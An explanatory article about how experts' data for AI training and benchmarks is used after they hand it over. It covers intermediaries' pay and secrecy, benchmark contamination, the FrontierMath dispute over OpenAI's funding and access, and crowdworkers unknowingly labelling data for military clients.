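# Honoring experts' preferences about how the data they create for AI is used

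## What data do experts make for AI, and who can use it afterwards?

AI developers, the organisations that train and test AI models, pay mathematicians, physicians, lawyers, programmers and other specialists to write problems, answers and gradings for those models. Much of this work passes through intermediaries, companies or nonprofits that recruit the contributors, check their work and hand it on. Contributors range from professors to crowdworkers who label images for a few cents each. Developers use training data to change a model's parameters, the numbers that determine how it responds, and evaluation data to measure what a model can do. A benchmark is a fixed set of evaluation data on which people score and compare models.

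Downstream use means anything that anyone does with the data after the contributor hands it over, and contributors may have preferences about it. A physician might gladly help a developer test whether a chatbot gives safe advice but refuse to help build one that could replace her. A mathematician might accept both uses but object to an army as the customer. Whether anyone can honor these preferences depends largely on what the contributor made and how many people have a copy.

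### What contributors produce

The simplest thing experts make for AI is a problem with a known answer. To test a model, an examiner gives it the problem and compares its answer with the known one. To train a model by reinforcement learning, a developer has it try the problem many times, scores each attempt in the same way, and adjusts the model's parameters to make whatever led to the successful attempts more likely. Developers are particular about difficulty because the model can't learn from comparing attempts that all fail or all succeed. Barber and Denain, who interviewed 18 people at developers and their suppliers for the research organisation Epoch AI, were told that a model should solve a task at least 2 or 3 percent of the time.

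Contributors also write model solutions, such as a full legal memo or a worked proof. A grader can compare a model's output with the solution, and a developer can train the model to imitate it, which is called supervised fine-tuning. Ranking takes less writing, because contributors only read two or more outputs and pick the best. Their choices can be used to compare two models, or to train a model to produce more of what people picked. *People Training OpenAI's AI Fired for Using AI to Train the AI* (Cox, 2026) describes contractors who rate and critique ChatGPT's replies to real users, partly to keep the replies from flattering users.

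Suppliers build simulated tasks for office work and programming. Each task includes a copy of a spreadsheet program or a company's chat system, an assignment to carry out in it, and often a program called a verifier that automatically checks whether the result is correct. Barber and Denain's interviewees said the usual price is $200 to $2,000 per task.

Medicine and law seldom offer one right answer for a program to check, so there experts write rubrics. A rubric breaks a good answer into criteria that a grader, usually another AI model, can mark one at a time. Suppose a physician writes a case about a woman with sudden chest pain after a long flight. Her rubric gives 5 points for raising the possibility of a clot in the lung and 3 for ordering the scan that would show it, and takes off 4 for sending the patient home. Lv, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating False Credit Propagation*,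 give the standard way to turn such marks into one number:

score = (w₁p₁ + w₂p₂ + … + wₖpₖ) ÷ (sum of the positive weights)

Here w is the weight of a criterion and p, between 0 and 1, is the grader's judgement of whether the response meets it. A response that names the clot but omits the scan and recommends sending the woman home scores (5 − 4) ÷ 8, or 0.125. A response that names the clot and recommends ordering the scan and keeping her in hospital scores 1.

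### The market and its pay

Demand for this work has made some intermediaries very large. Mercor, a San Francisco company founded in 2023, announced a $750 million funding round in November 2026 at a valuation of $20 billion. Its chief executive writes in *Organizing human intelligence for the entire economy* (Foody, 2026) that its network includes more than five million experts. Far fewer can be working at any one time. Human Resources Director's *When the people training AI are training themselves out of a job* (2026), citing The New York Times, reports a little over 30,000 contractors and total pay of somewhat more than $4 million a day. That is about $130 a day each, so many must work only an hour or two a day or earn much less than the widely reported rates.

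The Information reported that Mercor took in $614 million in the first half of 2026, about 91 percent of it from companies that build AI models. Around two-thirds of Mercor's revenue goes to contractors, according to *OpenAI、Anthropic背后的AI“数据工厂”，被曝上半年营收41.6亿，超过去年全年* (茄子, 2026), a Chinese summary of that report. Handshake, which began as a job site for college graduates, said in April that its annualised revenue had passed $1 billion, up from $550 million in January. A third company, Surge AI, was valued at $25 billion in 2025, according to Advisor Perspectives' *Some AI Gig Workers Make $1,000 an Hour. Can That Last?* (2026).

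Pay varies widely, even within a profession. AITraining.jobs' *The AI Training Rate Card*, a job board's tally of advertisements up to 4 December 2026, covers roles open to US residents. In law, medicine and finance, the median advertised rate ran from $24 an hour on one platform to $300 at Surge AI. These rates are offers and don't show how many hours of work anyone gets. Crowdworkers earn far less. Dawn's *Behind generative AI curtain is gruelling, low-paid human work* (2025) reports that a Venezuelan labeller in Colombia told the news agency AFP she earned between 5 and 25 cents a task.

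### One medical case and its copies

Mercor's benchmark of professional work, APEX, gives a fair idea of the first steps the chest-pain case would go through. Bencheck, Vidgen and colleagues (2025) report in *The AI Productivity Index* that Mercor interviews each expert for 30 to 45 minutes and then pays for a trial assignment. A physician who passes writes a prompt from her daily practice. Once a reviewer approves it, she writes the rubric, which a reviewer also checks. The secret medical cases in APEX have about 18 criteria each and come with three or four source documents.

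At this point the physician remembers the case and may have a draft on her laptop, but a non-disclosure agreement probably limits what she can do with either. Mercor has the prompt, documents and rubric. It can keep the case secret for testing, as it does with 100 medical cases in APEX. It can publish the case, as it did with 25 others, under a licence that lets anyone reuse them with attribution. Or it can sell the case. Mercor's *Off-the-shelf data* advertises more than 50,000 ready-made training tasks, including 250 in medicine, and promises buyers "the same datasets used by the world's top AI labs".

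Two of Barber and Denain's interviewees said that a buyer pays four to five times as much for exclusive access to a task, so an intermediary that expects six buyers earns more by selling to all of them. Data can also leak. Dina (2026) reported in *Mercor eyes a $20bn valuation and buys Deeptune* that Mercor had lost its work for Meta because of a data breach.

A developer that buys the case can use it for training, for testing, or for each at different times, and the seller may never know which. When Barber and Denain asked one founder how customers divided their use of the company's products between two kinds of training, the founder thought the question "pretty hard to answer". Even when Mercor keeps a case secret, it sends the prompt and documents to the developer's servers to score a model. It also has to send the rubric's criteria to a Google model, which does the marking. The companies'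 terms of service determine which of this data they may keep.

The chest-pain case finally reaches the model that the public uses, though the model doesn't store it as a file. Training on the case shifts the model's parameters very slightly, and the developer has no simple way to separate that shift from the effects of the rest of the training and remove it. Every customer then uses the model trained on the case, whether a clinic, an insurer or a ministry of defence. A contributor's work may also reach a military customer sooner, because the US Defense Department is a client of Scale AI, another large intermediary. Contributors often cannot tell who their work is for. One Mercor contractor, a former content marketer who uses the name Katya in 凤凰网's *他们的新工作，是教AI取代自己* (2026), heard her managers refer only to "the client".

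### The downstream uses

A contributor who wanted to draw lines could draw them between at least six uses:

- Scoring a finished model. The developer or an outsider runs the test and reports the result, and the model stays as it was.
- Tuning against a benchmark. The developer uses benchmark scores to choose between versions of a model during development, without training on the questions.
- Training. The data, including any rubric or verifier that rewards or penalises the model's outputs, change its parameters.
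- Resale. The intermediary or a later holder licenses the data to further developers.
- Public release. Anyone can download the data, including people who have made no promises about them.
- Use by particular customers, such as armed forces, police or a competitor of the contributor's employer.

A benchmark made for scoring models can also end up tuning them, even if nobody trains on its questions. *Measuring what Matters* (2025) points out that when a whole field works to improve on one benchmark, the techniques that survive are those that suit it. The scores can then drift away from what the test was supposed to measure.

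There is hardly any technical boundary between testing and training. Reinforcement learning needs a prompt and a way to score the response, which is what a test item consists of. The physician's 0.125 can go into a results table or back into the model as a reward, without her changing a word. Researchers openly train on HealthBench, OpenAI's set of 5,000 medical conversations with rubrics by physicians. *Alternating Reinforcement Learning with Contextual Rubric Rewards* (2026) trains on 4,000 of them and tests on the remaining 1,000. *RAR^2* (2026) splits HealthBench in the same proportion, and splits a benchmark of 1,100 tasks by finance and law experts in half. This is not dishonest, since the test items stay out of the training, but both papers train on four-fifths of what physicians wrote for a benchmark.

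Contamination, whether dishonest or careless, is the presence of evaluation data in a model's training data, which inflates the model's score. *On The Fragility of Benchmark Contamination Detection in Reasoning Models* (2025) compares two copies of a small model, one trained on 15,000 clean examples and the other on 10,000 clean examples plus six entire benchmarks, each repeated three times. The second copy averaged 53.3 percent on those benchmarks, against 42.5 percent for the first. *LLM Benchmark Datasets Should Be Contamination-Resistant* (2026) notes that people copy new benchmarks into code repositories, forums and other datasets, so developers can contaminate a model by accident when they next scrape the web.

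The usual defence is a held-out set, meaning questions or answers that the benchmark's makers withhold from the developer so that scores can be checked independently. This protects against leaks of the items themselves, but Angulo, Yeste and Espinos-Morato (2026) argue in *Benchmark Contamination* that it protects against nothing else. If the physician took her chest-pain case from a published case report, that report may be in the model's training data. A model with web access may look up the answer during the test. Or the training data may contain so many similar cases that the model has learned the pattern and can answer without reasoning.

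A model can learn the pattern of a test from similar tasks, which intermediaries sell. This matters to contributors who have agreed to testing but not to training. *APEX-Agents* (Vidgen, Mann and colleagues, 2026) published 480 tasks in banking, consulting and law with all their rubrics and model answers. The page for a later version, Mercor's *APEX-Agents 1.1*, is labeled "For evaluation only", but Mercor's catalogue offers developers 2,620 tasks under the APEX Agents name for training. *Expert data drives model performance* (Foody, Vidgen and Robinson, 2026) reports that an open model nearly doubled its score after training on 874 tasks that were in the style of the benchmark but not taken from it. The model started from a low base, having solved 3.8 percent of tasks at the first attempt. In corporate law the share tripled. The result comes from the company that sells the data, and it does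 not show how much of the gain came from legal skill and how much from familiarity with the format. Either way, a promise to keep an expert's own test questions out of training would not have prevented the gain.

### What contributors may want, and why

Many preferences are about how the data is used (for testing but not training, for example) or who receives it, whether a named company, a government or any military. A contributor might ask that a question stay secret for two years and then become public. Some researchers want their work open to all, while others want it kept off the web. Experts may also want credit. Although 137 experts worked on APEX, Bencheck and colleagues thank its expert annotators as a group, in one sentence.

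Different reasons call for different restrictions. Someone with a moral objection to weapons or surveillance needs to control who receives the data, and may not care whether it is used for testing or training. Someone who fears being replaced needs to restrict training, whoever does it. After Katya lost her marketing work to ChatGPT, Mercor invited her to teach a model to do that work, and she accepted because she needed the money. Carolina Perez Sands, a speech and language pathologist who trained models for Mercor, left for a job in sales after deciding that "my job is actually making this more of a monster." An anonymous contractor told Cox about staying and picking the worst answers on purpose. This is one person's account, but it suggests that developers have a practical reason to care what contributors think of the work.

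Some contributors care most about keeping the test valid. They may be happy for AI to improve but still insist on secrecy, because a leaked test no longer reliably measures what a model can do. A held-out set and a ban on training may be enough for them.

The preferences of people who worry that AI is advancing too fast are the hardest to satisfy. A ban on training with their data does not go far enough for them, because developers can also use a good test to build better models. Bencheck and colleagues argue in favour of their own benchmark that good benchmarking is "essential for effective hill climbing", which means improving a model step by step against a score. A contributor with this worry needs to know who will see the scores and who is paying for the test. Many of the mathematicians who wrote problems for FrontierMath, a benchmark of exceptionally hard mathematics, learned only afterwards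 that OpenAI had paid for it.

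## What happened when mathematicians learned who had paid for FrontierMath?

FrontierMath began as an attempt to write mathematics problems that no AI model could yet solve. The investor Nat Friedman paid for a pilot. In September 2024, as Scientific American reported, Epoch AI hired Elliot Glazer, who had recently finished a doctorate in mathematics, for the project. The problems came in three tiers of difficulty, from undergraduate to research level. More than 60 mathematicians wrote them, and Epoch advertised pay of $300 to $1,000 a problem, depending on quality.

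Contributors signed non-disclosure agreements covering the problems. Epoch also told them not to email their problems or type them into Overleaf or Colab, two popular online tools for writing papers and code, in case the problems leaked and ended up in a model's training data. An AI company had commissioned the problems, but a mathematician who followed these rules could easily assume that Epoch was keeping them away from AI companies.

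### From the paper to the apology

The paper that introduced FrontierMath in November 2024 didn't mention OpenAI in its first four versions. Press coverage explained that the questions stayed unpublished so that AI companies couldn't train on them. On 20 December OpenAI announced its o3 model, which scored 25.2 percent on the benchmark. No earlier model had scored more than 2 percent. Epoch posted a fifth version of the paper the same day. The Decoder's *OpenAI quietly funded independent math benchmark before setting record with o3* reports that this version contained a footnote thanking OpenAI "for their support in creating the benchmark". The footnote left out who owned the problems and who could read them, and Epoch apparently did not write to the contributors about it.

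A contractor who had worked on the dataset raised the matter in January 2025 on LessWrong, an online forum where many regulars worry about AI risk. Carina Hong, then a doctoral student in mathematics at Stanford, reported on X that six mathematicians who had contributed significantly to FrontierMath told her they hadn't known OpenAI would have exclusive access. Most were not sure they would have contributed if they had known.

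Six is a small share of the more than 60 contributors, and "not sure" is weaker than a refusal. Nobody seems to have surveyed the rest. In a comment on *Some lessons from the OpenAI FrontierMath debacle*, a forum post about the affair, one contributing mathematician said it was clear from the start that the project had an industry sponsor, "with OAI being an obvious guess". This person drafted an email withdrawing from the project but never sent it, and later thought staying had been the right decision. Others may have guessed too, but contributors should be told who is paying them.

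### What Epoch's contract allowed it to say

Within days Epoch apologised and published its terms. According to Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark*, OpenAI had commissioned 300 problems and owned all of them. OpenAI had the statements and solutions for all but 50, for which it would receive only the statements. Epoch could test any company's models on the problems and publish the results, but it needed OpenAI's written permission to share the questions or answers with anyone else. It also needed permission to reveal OpenAI's involvement publicly, which it requested before the November announcement and received shortly before o3 came out.

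Epoch gave two accounts of what this contract had allowed it to tell the mathematicians. Tamay Besiroglu, its associate director, was first to reply on the forum, and wrote that the contract had specifically prevented Epoch from disclosing the source of the money and OpenAI's access to much of the data. Fortune (2025) reported his apology in those terms. He regretted that Epoch had not negotiated harder for the right to tell contributors. In its later statement, Epoch said that the agreement "did not prevent us from disclosing to our contributors" that an AI company was sponsoring the work.

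Both accounts could be true. The contract could have barred Epoch from naming OpenAI but let it say "an AI company", and Besiroglu did say that Epoch had told some of the mathematicians about funding from a lab without naming it. If Besiroglu's comment is complete, Epoch's mistake was to sign a bad contract. But if the later statement is right, Epoch could always have told every contributor that an AI company was behind the project, and it told only some of them. That information might have been enough to make some contributors ask questions or leave.

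Besiroglu wrote that the contract kept Epoch from revealing the sponsor's access to the data. The later statement doesn't address whether Epoch could have privately told contributors that an unnamed sponsor would own their problems and hold most of the solutions. Hong's six mathematicians said they had not known about the sponsor's exclusive access.

Neither account explains why Epoch, which was free to name OpenAI from 20 December, went another month without telling contributors who had their work. Some people on the forum suspected that Epoch feared refusals. Others thought it more likely that one group of staff recruited mathematicians and another dealt with OpenAI, so nobody had the job of passing on the news. Outsiders can't tell which it was, but the result for contributors is the same. An organisation can prevent both problems by deciding, before it recruits anyone, who will tell contributors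 about a sponsor.

The missing information may have affected pay as well as consent. One forum participant pointed out that many people will work for less if they think they are helping a nonprofit rather than a large company. A mathematician who accepted $300 for a problem might have asked OpenAI for more.

### An unwritten promise not to train

Besiroglu also disclosed that Epoch had a "verbal agreement" with OpenAI that the company would not use the problems to train models. He gave some reasons to trust that agreement: OpenAI employees had publicly described FrontierMath as "strongly held out", developers themselves gain a lot from an uncontaminated test, and OpenAI had supported Epoch's plan for a held-out set.

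Several of his readers told him to get the promise in writing, and one offered an even-money bet that OpenAI would refuse. A contributor to the benchmark answered that a written promise wouldn't be very reassuring either, because it was hard to see how anyone would check it and developers often train on data without noticing. Someone else replied that a signed promise would at least expose OpenAI to greater legal risk if a whistleblower later revealed a breach. Both were right, because a written promise is easier to enforce once a breach is discovered but doesn't help anyone discover it.

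The held-out set was supposed to help detect whether a developer had trained on the solutions it held. If a model does much better on problems whose solutions its developer has than on comparable problems whose solutions it lacks, the developer may have trained on the solutions. But the set did not exist when Besiroglu cited it as a safeguard. An Effective Altruism Forum user who writes as bruce collected the exchanges at the time, including Glazer's correction that Epoch was still developing the set. So when OpenAI announced o3's score of 25.2 percent, Epoch had no unseen problems to check it against. Glazer believed OpenAI had reported the score accurately but said Epoch couldn't vouch for it.

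When Epoch later tested the public version of o3, the model scored lower than OpenAI had announced, but this isn't good evidence of cheating. BusinessGhana's *OpenAI’s o3 AI model scores lower* notes that OpenAI's December results included a lower figure that matched Epoch's, and that the released o3 was a different model from the one OpenAI had demonstrated. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)* adds that OpenAI may have given the model better tools or more computing time, and that OpenAI's run used 180 problems while Epoch's used 290.

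Epoch's later comparisons are more informative. Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.4 Pro solved 52 percent of the 237 problems in the first three tiers whose solutions OpenAI had, and 42 percent of the 53 whose solutions it lacked. A gap in that direction is what one would expect if OpenAI had trained on the solutions. But in a harder fourth tier, which Epoch added in 2025, the model solved 25 percent of the problems OpenAI had and 55 percent of those OpenAI had never seen. Neither difference was statistically significant, and a held-out set of about 50 problems could reveal only a large effect. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4* reports that an earlier model, GPT-5 Pro, solved eight of the fourth-tier problems at least once, including five that OpenAI lacked. The scores therefore show no sign that OpenAI broke its word about training.

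### Tuning without training

Many of the objectors were more worried about tuning than about training on the problems, which they did not expect OpenAI to do. Suppose a team at OpenAI wants to know which of ten changes to its training recipe makes a model better at mathematics. It trains a small model with each change, tests all ten on FrontierMath, and uses the best recipe for its next large model. OpenAI has kept its promise not to train on the problems, but the mathematicians' work has still helped make the next model stronger.

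OpenAI's exclusive access mattered a great deal to people who worried about the speed of AI progress. One commenter on *Some lessons from the OpenAI FrontierMath debacle* had no objection to Epoch keeping a private benchmark and running it on each new release. A developer learns little from one score for a finished model. But OpenAI could run the test whenever it liked, including on half-trained models and small experiments, and the commenter thought this would plausibly be "fairly helpful for making better systems faster".

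The post describes another possible use. Some developers train one model to judge each step of another model's reasoning, so that the model being judged can learn which steps were good and not only whether the final answer was right. To test the judging model, they need hard problems with trustworthy solutions, which FrontierMath provides. The post argues that a promise not to train on FrontierMath would have allowed this use, but it doesn't allege that OpenAI did this.

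Nat McAleese, a researcher at OpenAI, replied for the company in a statement that bruce also recorded. He wrote that OpenAI had not used FrontierMath to guide the development of o1 or o3 "at all", and had not trained on the problems, on anything derived from or inspired by them, or on any data aimed at the benchmark. He was confident because OpenAI had downloaded FrontierMath long after it finalized o3's training data, and had looked at o3's results only after choosing which version of the model to announce.

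This is a much better answer than the verbal agreement, because it covers tuning and gives a reason that someone inside the company could check. The dates also fit, since Epoch began collecting the problems in earnest around September 2024 and OpenAI announced o3 in December, leaving hardly any time to build the model around them. But McAleese was describing two finished models and made no commitment about the next ones, for which OpenAI would have the problems from the start. He also called hard, uncontaminated benchmarks "incredibly valuable", and the contractor who had raised the matter wondered what they were valuable for, if not for guiding development. Publicity is one answer, since o3's FrontierMath score was a highlight of its launch, but OpenAI could have had that without owning the problems.

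Some commenters doubted that access made much difference, arguing that OpenAI could set aside some of its own training problems as a test, or hire mathematicians itself and lose only a little time. The post's author thought such a test would be less effective but agreed that hiring would not take long, assuming that the mathematicians "would be equally willing to contribute directly to OpenAI". That assumption is doubtful for Hong's six. If Epoch's name brought in people who would have turned OpenAI down, OpenAI got work through Epoch that it could not have bought directly.

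### Public knowledge and private help

Epoch's defenders also argued that the benchmark was worth having even if it helped OpenAI. Governments and the public need to know how capable AI is becoming, and in late 2024 the existing mathematics tests were too easy to show it. One forum participant, who agreed that Epoch had made a mistake, guessed that the benefit of informing the world outweighed the harm of speeding up one company. This person thought that how suddenly AI becomes extremely powerful matters more than the year it happens, and that it was unclear whether FrontierMath made the change any more sudden. An opponent replied that the year matters too, and that scores do little good unless whoever publishes them also explains the dangers.

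Another commenter gave a practical reason for letting developers run the test themselves, which is that getting the best performance out of a model can be very expensive. The commenter put OpenAI's bill for one other benchmark at around $400,000, a trivial sum for OpenAI but the salaries of two or three researchers at Epoch.

Most of the public knowledge gained from FrontierMath did not depend on OpenAI having the problems. Epoch could have kept them to itself, run every new model and published the scores. The public benefit that has to outweigh the help to OpenAI is therefore only what the actual arrangement added compared with a private benchmark. That could still be large if the benchmark would not have existed without OpenAI's money. Epoch says it approached several potential funders before it partnered with OpenAI, but not whether any of them offered enough.

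Even if the defenders are right about the balance, they have only shown that Epoch was right to build the benchmark. Epoch should still have told mathematicians who the sponsor was before they contributed, since those who agreed with the defenders would have taken part anyway and the rest should have had the chance to decline.

Contributors' views on exclusive access also depend on what they want. Someone who cares about fair comparisons between companies will dislike letting only one of them practise on the problems. Someone who fears fast progress might prefer that one company have access rather than five, and would most like none to have it.

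### What Epoch did next

Epoch promised to tell future contributors about industry funding and data access before they took part. It seems to have kept this promise with the fourth tier, a set of about 50 problems that can take specialists weeks to solve. Epoch finished the set at a symposium in 2025, and told prospective participants on the event's website that OpenAI was paying and would have the problems "for evaluations", apart from a held-out set. This held-out set was also better protected than the one in the first three tiers, where OpenAI could read every question and lacked only some of the solutions, which its staff could in principle have worked out. In the fourth tier, Epoch withheld 20 of the 48 private problems entirely. However, the phrase "for evaluations" does not rule out using the other problems for tuning, since tuning is done by running evaluations.

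Ownership changed with Epoch's next benchmark, FrontierMath: Open Problems. Schmidt Sciences, a philanthropic funder, supported the work, and Epoch AI's *About FrontierMath* describes Epoch as the sole owner. The benchmark consists of questions that mathematicians have tried and failed to answer, so there are no solutions to leak. A pilot with 14 problems appeared in January 2026. By the end of July there were 50, of which AI had solved three, according to Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026).

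The questions are public, and Epoch sells access to the verifiers. The money helps pay mathematicians for more problems. Any company can buy access on the same terms, though so far only OpenAI has.

Because a verifier scores attempts automatically, a buyer could also use it to reward a model in reinforcement learning. Every attempt at an unsolved problem would fail at first, so the buyer could start training on easier variants with known solutions, like those Epoch uses to test its verifiers. Other problems require beating a record, for example by finding a curve with more rational points than any yet found. On these, the buyer could reward a model for getting closer to the record, long before the model beats it.

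Epoch AI's *FrontierMath* announcement of January 2026 requires buyers to notify Epoch and the mathematician who contributed the problem if the verifier accepts a solution, and provides for joint publication. It also leaves contributors free to keep working on their own problems. These conditions protect mathematicians who want credit or who don't want to learn of a solution from a press release. But neither the announcement nor Epoch's later pages on the benchmark state any limit on using the verifiers for training or tuning. The contract with OpenAI may contain one that Epoch has not made public.

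Perhaps fewer contributors would want such a limit here. Epoch asked mathematicians for problems they would like to see solved, and someone who has been stuck on a question for ten years may be delighted if a company trains a model that can answer it. Those who object can now find out about OpenAI's purchase before they submit anything, but they still can't contribute on the condition that OpenAI is excluded.

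Withholding a verifier also would not always keep a developer from using a problem. One of the open problems asked for a Hadamard matrix of order 668, a square grid of 1s and −1s with 668 rows in which any two rows agree in exactly half of their places. A student could write a program to check that in a few minutes. In August 2026 a researcher at Anthropic, which had not bought access, reported a solution by three people and the company's model Claude, and Epoch AI provisionally marked the problem as solved by AI. Controlling the verifier gives Epoch some power only over problems whose answers are hard to check.

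Ericson (2025) responded to the affair in *Open open benchmarks* by suggesting that people who work on computer-checked proof should build tests with no non-disclosure agreements, while admitting that there was no money in it. Epoch has since moved some way in this direction. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) presents 68 unsolved problems posed by Paul Erdős, with the problems and the code to run the test open to everyone. No company gets special access, though this openness also means that nobody can stop a company from using the problems, and Epoch expects solutions to end up in training data.

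The original benchmark has nearly served its purpose. In June 2026 Epoch corrected most of the 42 percent of problems that had errors and removed a few, leaving 338, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)*. GPT-5.4 Pro had solved 38 percent of the fourth tier earlier in the year. In September OpenAI announced in *GPT-6 Astra* that its new model had reached 98 percent.

That weakens one of Besiroglu's reasons for trusting the verbal agreement. OpenAI had an interest in keeping FrontierMath out of its training data for as long as it could learn something from the scores, and it can learn little from a test on which its best model gets 98 percent. The problems are also less useful for training a model that can already solve nearly all of them, although they could still help to train a smaller one. OpenAI still owns the 300 problems it first commissioned, and Epoch has not announced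 a written version of the promise.

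## How much are people who make AI data told about its use?

Like Epoch with FrontierMath, several other intermediaries that recruit experts describe the purpose of the work in general terms and don't name the client. Crowdworkers often learn even less, and some may have worked for the US military without knowing it.

### What intermediaries tell experts

Handshake pays graduate students and researchers to write prompts for large language models (LLMs), the kind of model behind chatbots, and to evaluate the answers. It won't tell them which developers it works with because "we can't share names due to confidentiality agreements". It describes its clients as "leading labs focused on building general-purpose LLMs".

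DataAnnotation, which Wikiwand's *Surge AI* lists as a subsidiary of Surge, offers licensed professionals in law, finance and medicine $50 an hour or more. The company explains in its *Frequently Asked Questions* that "your work trains AI models to generate better, more accurate responses", without naming a client.

These answers leave out much of what an expert might want to know. A lawyer who objects to military work isn't helped by hearing that she will help build a general-purpose model, because the developer can sell that model to an army. Handshake's answer to the question "Are there ethical considerations?" only describes how contributors can catch errors and bias in the models.

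Mercor's *Social Media and Internet Use Policies* forbid contractors to name clients online, and Mercor also tells them to leave client names and datasets off their résumés. Some contractors presumably learn who the client is, since the rule would otherwise have little point. Mercor is less secretive about what the data is for, and one of the lines it suggests for a LinkedIn profile begins "Developed training data for large language models by formulating coding problems".

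Someone posted what appears to be a Mercor project brief on Glassdoor, where people review employers anonymously. It identifies the client only as "a leading AI lab in the United States" but states that the project will produce an evaluation set for difficult online research. An anonymous post is weak evidence, though this one fits Mercor's rules. If it is genuine, the experts would have known they were writing a test, but not whether the lab planned to tune its models against it or train on it later.

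Contributors can't easily learn more by asking each other. The *Community Guidelines* of Outlier, Scale AI's platform for experts, forbid them to disclose customers' identities or to discuss projects outside approved channels, even with other contributors. HumanSignal, another supplier, requires its contractors to keep client names and project details secret even after a project ends, according to its *Conduct & confidentiality*.

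Contractors also learn much of the detail late. Mercor gives "essential project context" in onboarding calls, after contractors have accepted an offer. They can email questions before then and leave a project at any time, but someone who has waited a week or two for a background check, and perhaps turned down other work, has a reason to stay. Mercor lets contractors read each agreement before signing but won't change individual sections, so an expert can't negotiate a right to know who the client is.

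Clients learn much more about the contributors. Mercor shows contractors' profiles to companies considering them. Outlier's *Privacy Policy* allows it to share contributors' personal information with clients to prove that it has checked the contributors' identities.

### Crowdworkers and military customers

In October 2017 Google sent satellite images to CrowdFlower, a crowdwork company later renamed Figure Eight, with instructions for labelling the objects in them. Google needed the labels for Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that used AI to help analysts sort drone video and choose targets. The Intercept reported in 2019 that the crowdworkers did not know that Google or the military was involved. Will Pleskow, an account executive at Figure Eight, confirmed this and said customers could choose whether to identify themselves, but "most of the time, it's kept anonymous."

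A former worker told The Intercept that contributors usually got some reason for a task, such as drawing boxes around a product "to help machines recognize it". That reason applies to nearly all image labelling, so it can't help anyone decide whether to take part.

Figure Eight's *Master Terms of Service* let contributors refuse any task but required them to keep all information in a job confidential. A worker who wondered why she was marking buildings in aerial photos was therefore not allowed to show the photos to someone who might recognise the place.

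When Google's own employees found out about Maven, several resigned, others protested, and Google announced that it would not renew the contract. Pleskow knew of no ethical concerns among Figure Eight's workers after the news broke. That is poor evidence that they approved, because many could not have known that the images they labelled were for Maven.

Appen, an Australian company, claims a workforce of a million people who speak more than 500 languages. The Pulitzer Center's *Gig Workers in Africa Have Been Helping the US Military* (2026), an investigation by the Bureau of Investigative Journalism, found that US military agencies had awarded Appen contracts worth $17 million between 2005 and 2020. Three subcontracts, worth $287,500 in total, were for language data for a "tactical language interpreter", and one of them mentioned the Rivet Joint, a spy plane that intercepts communications.

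According to the reporters, Appen told none of its gig workers that they might be working for the US military. Hassan, who transcribed and collected Somali speech, remembered receiving instructions for each task but no explanation of where the data was going. Ismail, who left Somalia as a child, transcribed Somali recordings for Appen between 2015 and 2018 while living in a Kenyan refugee camp. He could not see his project manager's real name, and he and his friends used to ask each other what the recordings were for.

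Two of the military contracts mention Somali, one for a database of telephone conversations and the other for Air Force research on speech technology. Appen also looked for Somali speakers in Kenya, so it is plausible that people like Ismail supplied data for the military. But the reporters could not connect his recordings with either contract, and they found no sign that the Somali contracts were related to the spy plane. They also could not establish what the Air Force did with the language data it bought for the plane, which might have been used to process intercepted speech or only to train the crew.

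The reporters interviewed nine former Appen managers, all of whom described the military projects as closely guarded. One, who had managed teams of Somali workers, recalled a project that made him feel he was "part of a war somewhere", but he could not get further answers about it. The reporters also filed freedom of information requests with several US military units. Most didn't reply or found no relevant records, and one sent 720 completely blacked-out pages. Appen did not respond to requests for comment.

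The investigation therefore shows that Appen had military customers and kept this from its workers. It doesn't show that any particular worker served those customers, and since the contracts end in 2020, it can't show what Appen does now. Some retellings go further. Kauffman (2026) wrote in *Done Data Work?* that Appen's workers had contributed to systems used for surveillance of Palestine and Venezuela. The reporters traced flights by Rivet Joint planes near both places but did not establish that Appen's data was used on board.

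By her own account, Kauffman joined Amazon Mechanical Turk, a crowdwork platform, in 2015 while recovering from health problems. She had studied geology, so she was pleased to find satellite images to label for a requester called GeoHIVE. For several years she marked whales, nesting cranes and the tortoises of the Galapagos Islands. Then one day she was instructed to mark "border crossings", and the examples showed footpaths and single tyre tracks in a desert. Each set of 10 to 15 pictures paid 25 to 65 cents. She stopped after a few sets because she suspected someone would use the labels to catch people.

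When Kauffman looked up GeoHIVE, she found that it belonged to Maxar Intelligence, which had contracts with the US Departments of Defense and Homeland Security. She never learned who had requested the border-crossing tasks, and she says the project may have been a good one. The requester's name had been on the screen from the beginning, but it meant nothing to her until the tasks changed. One sentence about the purpose of the work would have been more useful.

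Even an intermediary that tries to screen its clients may not know enough about how they will use the data. *'I hope this isn't for weapons'* (Miceli, 2024) describes a Syrian refugee named Fatma who was labelling satellite images for a company in Bulgaria in 2019. Fatma thought the buildings and vehicles looked familiar and hoped the work was not for weapons. Her manager told Miceli that the company rejected requests related to warfare and that this client was developing automatic piloting systems for air transport. The client's website confirmed this but also advertised the technology for drones, including surveillance drones.

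### Why intermediaries keep names secret

Intermediaries have several reasons for secrecy. Most of them can justify withholding the client's name, but few can justify withholding the purpose.

The usual explanation for telling contributors little is that clients insist on secrecy. Kaya Tasks' *How do clients use my work?*, a help page for people who label images, says that clients rarely describe their models because the details are their "secret sauce", and that contracts usually prevent the company from naming clients. The concern is fair, because if a developer suddenly hires 200 tax lawyers, its competitors can guess what it plans to sell. But they would learn almost nothing from a notice that the lawyers' work will train an unnamed company's commercial chatbot. Occasionally the purpose alone would reveal the client or an unannounced product. The intermediary then has to be vague, but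 it could still tell contributors what the work will not be used for.

An intermediary could also name the client and rely on the confidentiality agreements that contributors already sign. This is realistic for 60 mathematicians but much less so for a million crowdworkers, because a leak is more likely when more people know the client's name.

Intermediaries also want to keep their clients, because an expert and a developer who dealt with each other directly could split the intermediary's share. Mercor's *Terms of service* therefore prohibit contractors from working for any client Mercor introduces them to until two years after they leave, unless Mercor consents. Hiding the client's name makes this rule easier to enforce. This is a commercial reason to conceal who the client is, but not what the client will do with the work.

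Some secrecy protects the quality of a test. A doctor who compares answers from two models may favor the one made by a company she likes, so the developer should hide which model wrote which answer. It can still tell her who is paying. Sometimes the developer also has to hide the exact purpose for a while. For example, people who knew they were being tested on whether they reward flattery would grade differently. The developer can tell them at the start that they are helping to test a commercial chatbot, and explain the exact purpose afterwards.

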